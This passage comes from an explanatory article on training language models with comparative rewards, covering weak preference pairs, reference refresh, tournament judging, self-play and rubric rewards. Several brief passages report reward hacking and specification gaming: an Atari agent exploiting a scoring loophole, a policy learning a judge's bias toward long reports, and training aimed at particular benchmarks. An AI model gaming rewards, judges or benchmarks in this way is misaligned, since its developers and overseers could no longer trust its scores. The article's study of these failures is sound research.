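Headings are a matter of style, so Geng and colleagues also tested general ability. They took UltraFeedback, a collection of ranked answers, and removed the answers of every model that people rated about as high as the small Llama model, or higher. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training, 56.1 after imitating the preferred answers that remained, and 64.5 after preference training on the same data instead. The small Llama model averaged 57.8 before training, 54.0 after imitation, and 59.0 after preference training.

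In another experiment, the preferred answers were the 8B model's own, and the rejected ones came from a 3B model in the same family. No preferred answer could therefore be better than what the 8B model already wrote. Training on these pairs raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 63.2 when Geng and colleagues reversed the pairs, and to 62.7 when they trained the model to imitate its own answers. The gain is small, and the score on one reasoning benchmark fell by 1.3 points. But because the reversed pairs lowered the average, it is hard to attribute the gain to preference training in general.

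The largest test used Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for turning a Llama base model into an assistant. Its preference data contain answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored these answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but replaced the answers with pairs from two small models and always marked the answer from the larger of the two as preferred. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

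| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several models, most of them much stronger | 63.0 |

The larger model doesn't always write the better answer, but GPT-4o preferred its answer in 80.5 per cent of the best-performing pairs. Using GPT-4o's preferences instead of model size to label the pairs gave an average of 62.9, so the cheap labels based on size worked about as well.

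Some of the improvement could come from learning a stronger model's methods. On one mathematics benchmark, training raised the Tülu model's score from 31.2 to 42.6, but the 3B Qwen model that supplied the examples scores 63.1. Instruction following is better evidence of learning beyond the examples. The Qwen model scores 64.0 on it, and training on its answers raised the Tülu model's score from 71.3 to 78.6. On school mathematics problems, training on pairs from the two Llama models raised the Tülu model's score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the better Llama model scores 75.7.

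### How good the preferred answers must be

Geng and colleagues then built a data set from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the models' answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps brought no further improvement.

The preferred answers also had to be reasonably good. The best results came from models about as good as the student or better, and better answers beyond that level added little. The 1.5B Qwen model, 11.4 points below the student on average, still helped, but less than the size of the gap would predict.

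Two data sets made the student worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. Geng and colleagues noticed that the student became less likely to write either kind of answer. They suspect it was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

The lower limit is a problem for a company that keeps using the same frozen copy. The copy's reports match the model's level at first, but fall further below it as training continues. Training the model to prefer them to a weaker model's reports will therefore probably teach it less and less, even if every pair is ranked correctly.

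### Why a difference can help a better student

Geng and colleagues prove that this kind of learning works in logistic regression, a simple method of classification. Each input is a list of numbers, and a classifier sorts inputs into two classes by which side of a plane they fall on. An arrow at right angles to the plane represents the classifier. If inputs are equally spread in all directions, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct classifier's arrow, $\theta^*$.

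Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label the same inputs, and $\theta_c$ is more accurate. Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two adjustments cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, each update moves it in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

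The better teacher's arrow points more nearly the right way, so this difference always has a part that points towards $\theta^*$, even if both teachers are poor. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student's and the two teachers' arrows make with $\theta^*$. A small step improves the student if

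$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,s,$$

where $s$ measures how far the errors in the difference point the same way as the student's own. When inputs have thousands of dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles to each other, so $s$ is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70 and 60 per cent can improve a student that is already 80 per cent accurate.

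But the improvement in this example is tiny. If the errors are exactly at right angles, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2 per cent. Training slightly more than twice as long brings it back to 80, and training indefinitely lowers it to about 57, worse than either teacher. Learning from the teachers' difference helps the student at first, but the errors eventually outweigh the benefit. Language models are much more complicated, so these figures don't predict how much one would gain, but they show why the length of training matters.

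### The missing stopping point

The model that averaged 81 headings had started to turn nearly every word into a heading. It had learned from the pairs that three headings are better than two, and it extended that pattern far beyond any sensible number. The pairs contained no information about whether four headings are better than three, or eighty worse than ten.

DPO slows down as the model learns to separate the answers, but it has no target at which to stop. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) explains that a pair produces only a weak update once the model strongly favours the preferred answer. This may also partly explain why very large gaps in quality don't help more than moderate ones. Imitation does have a target, the examples themselves, but the model that imitated nine headings overshot it too.

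A pair's answers can also differ in ways that the developer didn't intend to teach. The 3B Qwen model resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, less well than the 1.5B model does. After training on pairs that favoured the 3B model, the Tülu model's average score for resisting them fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the pairs taught it to resist them less well. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the choice of prompts may account for much of the fall.

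A developer can check the model on separate tests and stop training when it gets worse, or use a limit such as a capped reward. But someone has to know how much of a trait is too much, which is easy for headings and harder for a trait like caution in a research report.

### Ranked play in video games

Researchers in robotics and game playing had already used comparisons to surpass their examples. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called T-REX. For most of the Atari games they tested, they recorded twelve attempts by a program at different stages of training and ranked them from worst to best. They then trained a neural network to score what was on the screen, with the game's own score hidden, so that clips from better attempts got higher totals. A new program then learned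 to play the game in a way that got high scores from the network.

The new program outscored the best recording in seven of eight Atari games. It averaged 221 points in Breakout, against 32 for the best recording, and 587 in the racing game Enduro, against 84. In Hero it scored 0, while the best recording scored 13,235. The network had also learned to prefer long, indecisive games of Pong.

In a simulated robotics task, T-REX still worked when up to about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. It also worked when Brown and colleagues assumed that later recordings were better than earlier ones. A company with saved copies of its model could rank the copies' reports the same way, by assuming that later copies write better ones.

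In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed the need for a ranking. Their method, D-REX, trains a program to imitate the recordings, then makes it play with more and more random moves. They assume that each increase in randomness makes the program play worse. D-REX beat the best recording in eight of nine tasks. In Q\*bert it averaged 22,544 points, compared with 850 for the best recording, by exploiting a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

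They also prove a condition under which the new program must surpass the average recording:

$$J^*-J_D>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J^*$ is the best possible result and $J_D$ is the recordings' average. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the new program's behaviour is from the best possible behaviour, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the learned reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step can use up 2 points of the possible improvement. The condition is harder to meet when the examples are already good, because there is less room for improvement. The error $\epsilon$ also includes errors in situations that no recording contains, which a program that plays better than the recordings is likely to reach.

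*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes a related criticism, that both methods learn a reward once and keep it fixed while the program moves into unfamiliar situations. It also points out that more randomness may not always mean worse play in complicated tasks. Its own method instead uses a mixed collection of recordings to estimate each demonstrator's skill.

### Later tests with language models

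In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested delta learning on Nemotron-8B, a model trained to reason. Training on pairs of unchecked answers from two weak models improved its mathematics about as much as training on pairs of verified right and wrong solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Training it to imitate the better of the two weak models made it worse. Using stronger models for the preferred solutions hardly changed its results in mathematics but improved them in science and programming.

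Another of their experiments complicates the explanation. They trained four versions of the model, each on a different kind of pair: right answers preferred to wrong ones, wrong to right, right to right, and wrong to wrong. All four scored higher in mathematics than the original model, at between 71.9 and 73.0 compared with about 71.1. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But solutions with wrong answers presumably contain worse reasoning on average, so preferring them to right ones should have made the model worse. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the training itself and not from which solution was preferred. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversing the pairs did make the model worse.

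In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to combine weak pairs from several sources. Training Qwen3-8B on pairs from two small DeepSeek-R1 models raised its average on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to 77.2. Training separate copies on pairs from each of three model families, then merging the changes to their parameters, raised the average to 79.3. Training a single copy on all the pairs together raised it to only 74.9.

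Their results on web search show that merging directions from different sources can offset some of the excesses of each. Training on pairs from two versions of the search model Search-R1 improved the student's answers, but the student then verified information in only 5 per cent of cases, down from 57, and adapted its searches in 89 per cent, up from 24. Pairs from two small Qwen3 models raised verification to 76 per cent and cut adaptive search to 15 per cent. The merged model did both in more than half of cases.

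A gap between a larger and a smaller model doesn't guarantee a useful direction. Pairs from ZeroSearch, another family of search models, lowered the student's score on one benchmark by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models trained on tasks of different difficulty and so learned different things.

### New abilities or more frequent successes

A higher average score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or only that it now succeeds more often on problems it could already solve sometimes. The Llama model, for instance, could already write headings. Researchers disagree about which kind of improvement reinforcement learning produces. The dispute is about which solutions the policy can produce, not what the reward can measure, since a program can recognize a correct solution that the policy never writes.

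Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. In one run, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but pass@256 fell. On another mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

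A model given more attempts is also more likely to guess the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had usually found at least one valid solution. They conclude that the training methods of the time mostly made existing solutions more frequent, and sometimes made rarer ones disappear. But imitating a stronger model's reasoning increased the range of problems a model could solve. Preference pairs from other models could do this too, because they contain text the student might never write, but we can't tell from average benchmark scores whether they do.

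Other researchers argue that models can go further with longer training (*ProRL*, 2025) or with a curriculum that controls the difficulty of the problems as the model learns (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026).

Matrenok and colleagues use the term sharpening for concentrating probability on solutions that a model can already find easily. In 2026 they explained why training for the best of $k$ attempts reduces sharpening. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, this objective is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary reward by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the success rate on that prompt of the policy that is optimal for the objective. With $k=4$, the multiplier is about 2.9 when the success rate is 10 per cent and 0.004 when it is 90 per cent, so training concentrates on the hard problems.

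On the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, models trained this way usually gained less on a single attempt than ordinarily trained models, but did better when they had many attempts. Matrenok and colleagues caution that even the better results with many attempts don't prove that a model has found a new strategy, because a solution that the original model would write once in a million attempts looks new in any test of a few hundred attempts.

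## Updating the reference as the model improves

A company whose model beats its frozen copy 99 times in 100 can freeze a newer copy and use it as the opponent. The win rate falls back towards 50 per cent, and most groups of reports contain both winners and losers again. Publishers of intelligence tests do something similar when they replace an old norm group with a new one. The new scores can't be compared with the old ones unless someone links the two scales.

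### Norms that go out of date

An IQ of 100 means average performance in the norm group. For most of the past century, each generation answered more questions correctly than the one before, a trend called the Flynn effect. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the gain in the United States was about three IQ points a decade. Old norms therefore inflate scores. American guidelines for diagnosing intellectual disability call for subtracting 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected the norms, and this correction can determine whether a court may impose the death penalty.

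IQ test publishers now collect new norms every 10 to 15 years, which resets the average to 100. The reset can lower a person's score even if their ability hasn't changed. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* examined the records of children in special education. Their IQs dropped substantially when the second test used newer norms than the first, but rose very slightly when both used the same norms.

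A publisher can measure how much the population has changed by giving the old and new tests to the same people. For the adult test WAIS-5, 186 people aged 16 to 90 took both it and its predecessor, about four weeks apart on average. Some took the old test first and others the new one, so that practice would affect both about equally. Winter and colleagues calculate from the results that scores had risen by 1.2 points a decade since the previous norms, well below the usual three. The averages of the two norm groups couldn't have shown this, because the publisher had set both to 100.

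### Linking and its errors

Testers can also link two scales through shared questions. Suppose an old and a new version of a mathematics test share ten questions, and the tester fits a separate Rasch scale to each version. The shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.5 logits on the old scale and −0.7 on the new one. The questions haven't changed, so the tester adds 1.2 logits to every new score to place it on the old scale.

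This works only if the shared questions are informative for both groups. If 200 people answer a question that matches their ability, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is about 0.14 logits, compared with about 0.53 if the question is 4 logits too easy for them. A question that everyone answers correctly can't link the two groups, and an old copy of the model that loses every comparison with the current one can't serve as a link either.

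When two versions have too little in common, testers can link them through the versions in between, but each link adds error. If the errors are independent, their variances add up. Four links with a standard error of 0.2 logits each give

$$\sqrt{4\times 0.2^2}=0.4,$$

and sixteen give 0.8. Errors in the same direction grow faster. If every link overstates the improvement by 0.1 logits, the total error is 0.4 after four links and 1.6 after sixteen.

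A chain of short links can still require far fewer comparisons than one long link. Suppose a new model is 8 logits better than the original copy, and the Bradley–Terry model describes their comparisons. Measuring the gap directly with a standard error of 0.4 takes about 18,600 comparisons, because the original almost never wins. With three intermediate copies spaced 2 logits apart, the developer needs about 240 comparisons per link, or about 950 in total, for the same standard error.

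### Making the improved policy the next reference

Reference refresh means replacing the reference model with the improved policy at intervals during training. The new reference can serve as the opponent, the anchor for the KL penalty, or both.

Best-of-$n$ sampling illustrates the effect of updating the reference. A developer draws four reports from the frozen copy, keeps the best, and trains the policy to write reports like it. If the training succeeds perfectly, the policy beats the copy 80 per cent of the time. The developer then freezes this policy as the new reference and repeats the process. If the training again succeeds perfectly, the resulting policy's reports are as good as the best of 16 from the original copy.

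| Round | Win rate over the previous copy | Win rate over the original copy | Equivalent single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | Best of 4 |
| 2 | 80% | 94% | Best of 16 |
| 3 | 80% | 98.5% | Best of 64 |
| 5 | 80% | 99.9% | Best of 1,024 |

The fifth round provides as much information as the first, and five rounds use only 20 reports per prompt instead of 1,024. But the win rate over the previous copy stays at 80 per cent, so the developer has to combine the results from all the rounds to see any progress. In this example, the odds of winning are 4 to 1 in each round, so after five rounds the odds of winning over the original reference are 1,024 to 1.

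### Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization

Refreshing the KL anchor can matter even if the reward doesn't depend on the reference. Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, using mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With this reward, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference's probability of each right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and of each wrong answer by 1. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't affect the odds of success, so

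$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}.$$

With $\beta=1$, one exact update raises a success rate of 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. If the developer makes the latest policy the reference before each further update, the next four updates raise the rate to about 7, 17, 36 and 60 per cent. If the reference stays fixed, the rate stays at about 2.7 per cent however long training continues, because the first update already produced the best policy for that reference.

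In general, $T$ exact updates with refreshes give the same policy as one update with penalty weight $\beta/T$, so in theory a weaker penalty can achieve anything that refreshing can. For example, a single update with $\beta=0.2$ could replace the five updates above.

In practice it helped a great deal. Zhang and Zhang's method, GGPO, subtracts from each answer's reward $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. For the best policy, this adjusted reward is the same for every answer to a prompt, so training reduces differences in adjusted reward within each group of answers. Zhang and Zhang compared GGPO with GRPO and with AGRO, an earlier method that reduces the variance of the same adjusted rewards. The table gives the average percentage of problems that a Qwen3-1.7B model solved across five benchmarks after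 8,000 updates.

| Method | Fixed reference | Refresh every 320 updates | Refresh every 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| AGRO | 41.5 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| GGPO | 33.0 | 45.0 | 46.6 |

The formula for exact updates can't explain these gains. At the experiments' setting of $\beta=0.01$, a single exact update would multiply the odds of success by about $10^{43}$ and leave nothing for a refresh to add. The benefit must therefore come from how real, imperfect updates behave. Zhang and Zhang attribute it to the refresh keeping the anchor close to the current stage of training. GRPO gained nothing from refreshing, so the benefit also depends on how the training method uses the reference.

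Zhang and Zhang do prove a guarantee for imperfect updates. One answer from the final policy succeeds, on average, nearly as often as the best of $K$ answers from the initial policy. The proof assumes that:

- rewards are right-or-wrong and answers have a maximum length;
- $\beta$ is at least of the order of that length in tokens, and each round changes the probability of each token only slightly;
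- the policy that writes the training answers stays close enough to the one being trained;
- every round uses fresh, independently drawn prompts, and the developer keeps the groups that are all right or all wrong;
- the network can come close to each round's target, and training finds a nearly optimal fit.

For fixed $\beta$, fitting errors are multiplied by a factor that grows with the square of the number of rounds. The guarantee also doesn't cover problems that the initial policy never solves, since the best of $K$ wrong answers is still wrong.

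The experiments did not come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens, the theorem requires a $\beta$ above about 2,000, and raising success from 1 to 60 per cent would then take more than 10,000 rounds. The runs refreshed the reference 50 times and discarded groups with equal rewards. Still, the result resembled the theorem's. A single answer from the trained model was right 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 38.6 per cent for the best of four answers from the initial model and 47.4 per cent for the best of eight.

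### Tournaments within the current group

A developer can also compare the policy's current outputs with one another instead of with a separate reference. The norm group then improves along with the policy. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train models for travel planning, research reports and other writing.

They started from a weakness in pointwise scoring. As the policy improved, its answers to the same request became more alike, and a judge model gave nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge scored the same answers again, each answer's score changed by about as much as the scores differed between answers, so GRPO was learning largely from noise. The scores crowded together even though no reference model was involved, as they had with QUEST's first reward.

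In ArenaRL, the judge reads two attempts together, including the reasoning and the searches behind each answer, and scores both. It then scores them again in the opposite order to offset any preference for the answer that comes first. Comparing every pair in a group of $N$ attempts takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a tournament that needs fewer.

In their preferred design, the policy writes one answer by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge compares the other $N-1$ answers with this one to produce a provisional ranking. A knockout tournament of another $N-1$ comparisons follows. It first pairs the highest-ranked answer with the lowest-ranked, so the best answers don't eliminate each other early. The final ranks are converted to evenly spaced rewards between 0 and 1.

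The table compares five designs with eight answers per group. The last column gives the trained model's win rate on travel tasks against fixed answers from strong commercial models. The rate was 16.4 per cent before reinforcement learning.

| Design | Comparisons per group | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
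| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every answer against every other | 28 | 32.9% |

Unlike comparison with a single anchor, the knockout compares the winners with each other, and it needs half as many comparisons as comparing every pair of answers. With 16 answers per group, it needs a quarter as many, 30 instead of 120.

With groups of 16, ArenaRL raised the win rate on travel tasks to 41.8 per cent, while GRPO with pointwise scores stayed at 16.4 per cent. On research reports, the win rate was 64.3 per cent for ArenaRL and 25.2 per cent for GRPO. These figures count only valid reports, which the ArenaRL model produced 99 per cent of the time and the GRPO model produced 17 per cent of the time.

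The comparison with GRPO isn't entirely fair, because GRPO's judge saw only the final answers. But Pref-GRPO, which compares every pair of final answers, reached 32.2 per cent on the travel tasks in a later test, so comparison seems to help even when the judge sees nothing else. The policy may also have learned Qwen3-Max's particular preferences, because that model was both the judge during training and one of the two judges in the evaluation. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since Zhang and colleagues found that the judges agreed with people 73.9 per cent of the time.

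*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extends the method. The judge also identifies the steps that decided each comparison, and training gives those steps extra weight, especially if they won a later round of the tournament. A language model turns successful strategies into short written instructions, and the policy receives the three most relevant ones with each new request. Without initial training on example answers, ArenaFlow reached 55.4 per cent on the travel tasks, compared with 35.9 for ArenaRL, and used about 30 per cent more tokens for judging. Without the stored instructions it reached 41.2, so much of the improvement came from better prompts. On a separate research benchmark with a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ArenaFlow scored 43.2 and ArenaRL 37.6.

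### Self-play in Go and chess

Game-playing programs are the clearest evidence that training on relative scores can make a system better than any human. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned Go only by playing itself. A new version replaced the current best one if it won at least 55 per cent of 400 games against it. After three days of training, the program won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, used self-play to surpass the strongest chess programs, which were already far better than any human.

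If the Bradley–Terry model holds and each new program beats its predecessor only 55 per cent of the time, then after 20 replacements the latest program beats the original about 98 per cent of the time. The opponent is always of similar strength, so each game gives almost as much information as a game can.

Self-play works so well in these games because the rules decide who won. A beginner can count the territory at the end of a Go game even if they don't understand the players' moves. The rules are equally accurate at every level of play and don't change while the program improves. The programs also searched through possible continuations before each move, which let them find better moves than they would have chosen at first sight, and then learned to predict the result of the search.

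A research report has no such rules. Comparing the policy with newer copies of itself removes the reference ceiling, but a judge still has to decide which report is better.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Winning against each successive reference doesn't guarantee progress if preferences form a cycle. Suppose three readers rank reports A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A then beats B by two votes to one, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. A developer who starts with B as the reference could replace it with A, then A with C, and then C with B. Every replacement would win two-thirds of the votes, and the model would be back where it started.

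Such circles occur even in games with unambiguous rules. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program won nearly all its games against KataGo by exploiting a blind spot, but human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, could easily beat it.

A developer can check whether training is going in circles by keeping old copies and comparing the new policy with all of them. If each of five versions beats the one before it 80 per cent of the time, the last should beat the original about 99.9 per cent of the time. A result of 70 per cent would mean that gains over the previous version don't fully carry over to comparisons with the original. Training against a mixture of old copies also makes it harder for the policy to win by exploiting a weakness of the latest copy.

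Training can also aim for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, as Yang and colleagues do in *Faster WIND*. In the example with three readers, that policy writes each report a third of the time. This gives training a clear goal but doesn't make the reports better, because the readers' votes don't identify a best one. Yang and colleagues prove that repeated best-of-$n$ sampling reaches such a policy, but they assume that every output has a score, which rules out circular preferences.

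### A better model or a different judge

If the reference and the judge both change, a steady win rate is hard to interpret. The model may have improved, or the new judge may just score the new reports higher.

A developer can solve this problem with shared comparisons, as testers do with shared questions. Suppose the company saves 100 pairs of reports, and the original judge prefers the newer report in 70 of them. If an updated judge prefers the newer report in 85 of them, the difference comes from the judge, because the reports are the same. The company can then have one judge compare reports from both periods.

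Saved pairs can't reveal a bias the judge has had from the beginning. A judge that has always overrated long reports will give the same verdicts on the saved pairs every time, while the policy learns to write longer reports in every round. The win rates look the same as if quality had risen. This error adds up across links instead of partly cancelling out. To detect it, the developer needs evidence from outside the chain, such as another judge or a test with known answers.

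### Distance from the original model

Refreshing the reference resets the KL penalty to zero, which weakens its protection against forgetting and reward hacking. In the example with $\beta=1$, no update moves the policy more than about 0.12 nats from its current reference, but after five updates the policy is about 2.1 nats from the original reference.

Some developers update the reference so that the model can move further from where it started. In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe images accurately, using easy, medium and then hard examples. They reset the reference after each stage so that a reference far from the current model wouldn't limit learning on the harder examples. They show mathematically that the final policy approximates the best one for the sum of the rewards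 from all the stages. By the same reasoning, an error that recurs in every stage's reward also counts several times.

A developer can update the opponent while keeping the original model as the anchor. In one version of repeated best-of-$n$ sampling, Yang and colleagues mix the original model back in after every round. Each output's new probability is a weighted geometric average of its probabilities under the best-of-$n$ policy, the current policy and the original model. They prove that with suitable weights this process converges to a policy that balances winning against staying close to the original model. Without the mixing, repeated sampling eventually produces only the highest-scoring outputs, including any whose high scores are mistakes. The anchor prevents this but also limits how far the policy can improve.

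### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models tend to reach the ceiling of a benchmark within one to three years, so the research group Epoch AI has to link tests continually. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks on a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had been tested on only a few of the benchmarks, and the models that benchmarks shared provided the links between them.

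The index uses the Rasch formula with one addition, a slope $\alpha$ for each benchmark. A model of capability $C$ has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

on a benchmark of difficulty $D$. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, expected scores rise from 20 to 80 per cent over about 13 points of capability. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same rise takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but over a narrower range.

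In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. The formula gives a model at that level an expected score of 99.8 per cent on ARC-AGI, and a model five points weaker 99.3 per cent. ARC-AGI can no longer separate such models, so harder benchmarks are needed.

Epoch AI also ensures enough overlap by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. The newest benchmarks have the opposite problem from ARC-AGI, because most models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result.

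The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI fixes its units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Each update re-estimates everything, so new results can slightly shift the values of old models. But unlike IQ scores on a renormed test, the index still shows progress over time. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved each year by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

A single number doesn't show differences between skills. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which would make their models' index scores too high.

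A model that ranks high on the index isn't necessarily good enough for a particular job either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

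## Rubrics and fixed criteria, and their own ceilings

Epoch AI could judge six models by the standard it expects of its employees, without comparing the models with one another. A developer can train a model the same way, using a criterion-referenced reward. This reward needs no reference model, so it has no reference ceiling, but it can't distinguish between outputs that all meet the standard.

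### Unit tests, checked answers and rubrics

The simplest criterion-referenced reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For code, developers write unit tests, short programs that each run one part of the code and check the result, and reward the policy for the share of tests its code passes. For open-ended work, they can use a rubric. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

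$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking an answer for correctness is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write reports on whether banning phones in schools raises marks, and grades them on five criteria.

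| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a direct answer | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cites five independent sources | 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States the size of the effect | 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses the strongest contrary study | 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has fewer than 2,000 words | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

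Rewards based on fixed criteria don't depend on what any other model writes. They also show what a report is missing. Report B, for example, needs to discuss the contrary study. But suppose reports C and D both meet every criterion, and D also finds the flaw that explains that study's unusual result. An expert would much prefer D. Both still earn 1, because the reward can't increase once a report meets every criterion.

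If the policy meets each of five criteria 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all eight reports in a group get full marks only about 1.5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per criterion, 67 per cent of groups are perfect, and those groups contribute nothing to the update. A longer rubric postpones the problem, since with 50 criteria, each met 99 per cent of the time, only about 2 per cent of groups are perfect. Real criteria are less independent, because a careful report tends to meet many of them at once, so perfect groups are probably more common than this.

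### Rubrics compared with reference answers

For each prompt, Gunjal and colleagues had a strong model read a reference answer and write 7 to 20 criteria. For a question about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, the criteria included using the right formula, recommending a safe dose for the first four hours, and explaining why doctors don't correct the whole imbalance at once.

They then trained a Qwen2.5-7B model with GRPO on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. HealthBench is a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. In the rubric versions below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

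| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points over a plain rating. A rubric written without the reference answer added 8.1, and one based on it added 12.0. The rubric format alone was therefore hardly better than a reference answer, and turning a good answer into explicit criteria worked best. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it may favour models trained with them. In Gunjal and colleagues' other experiments, rubrics had a small advantage over rating against a reference answer.

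Longer rubrics worked better than short ones. In a separate test, keeping only the criteria marked as essential lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.9 per cent. Removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others raised it to 38.8 per cent.

### Identical scores during training

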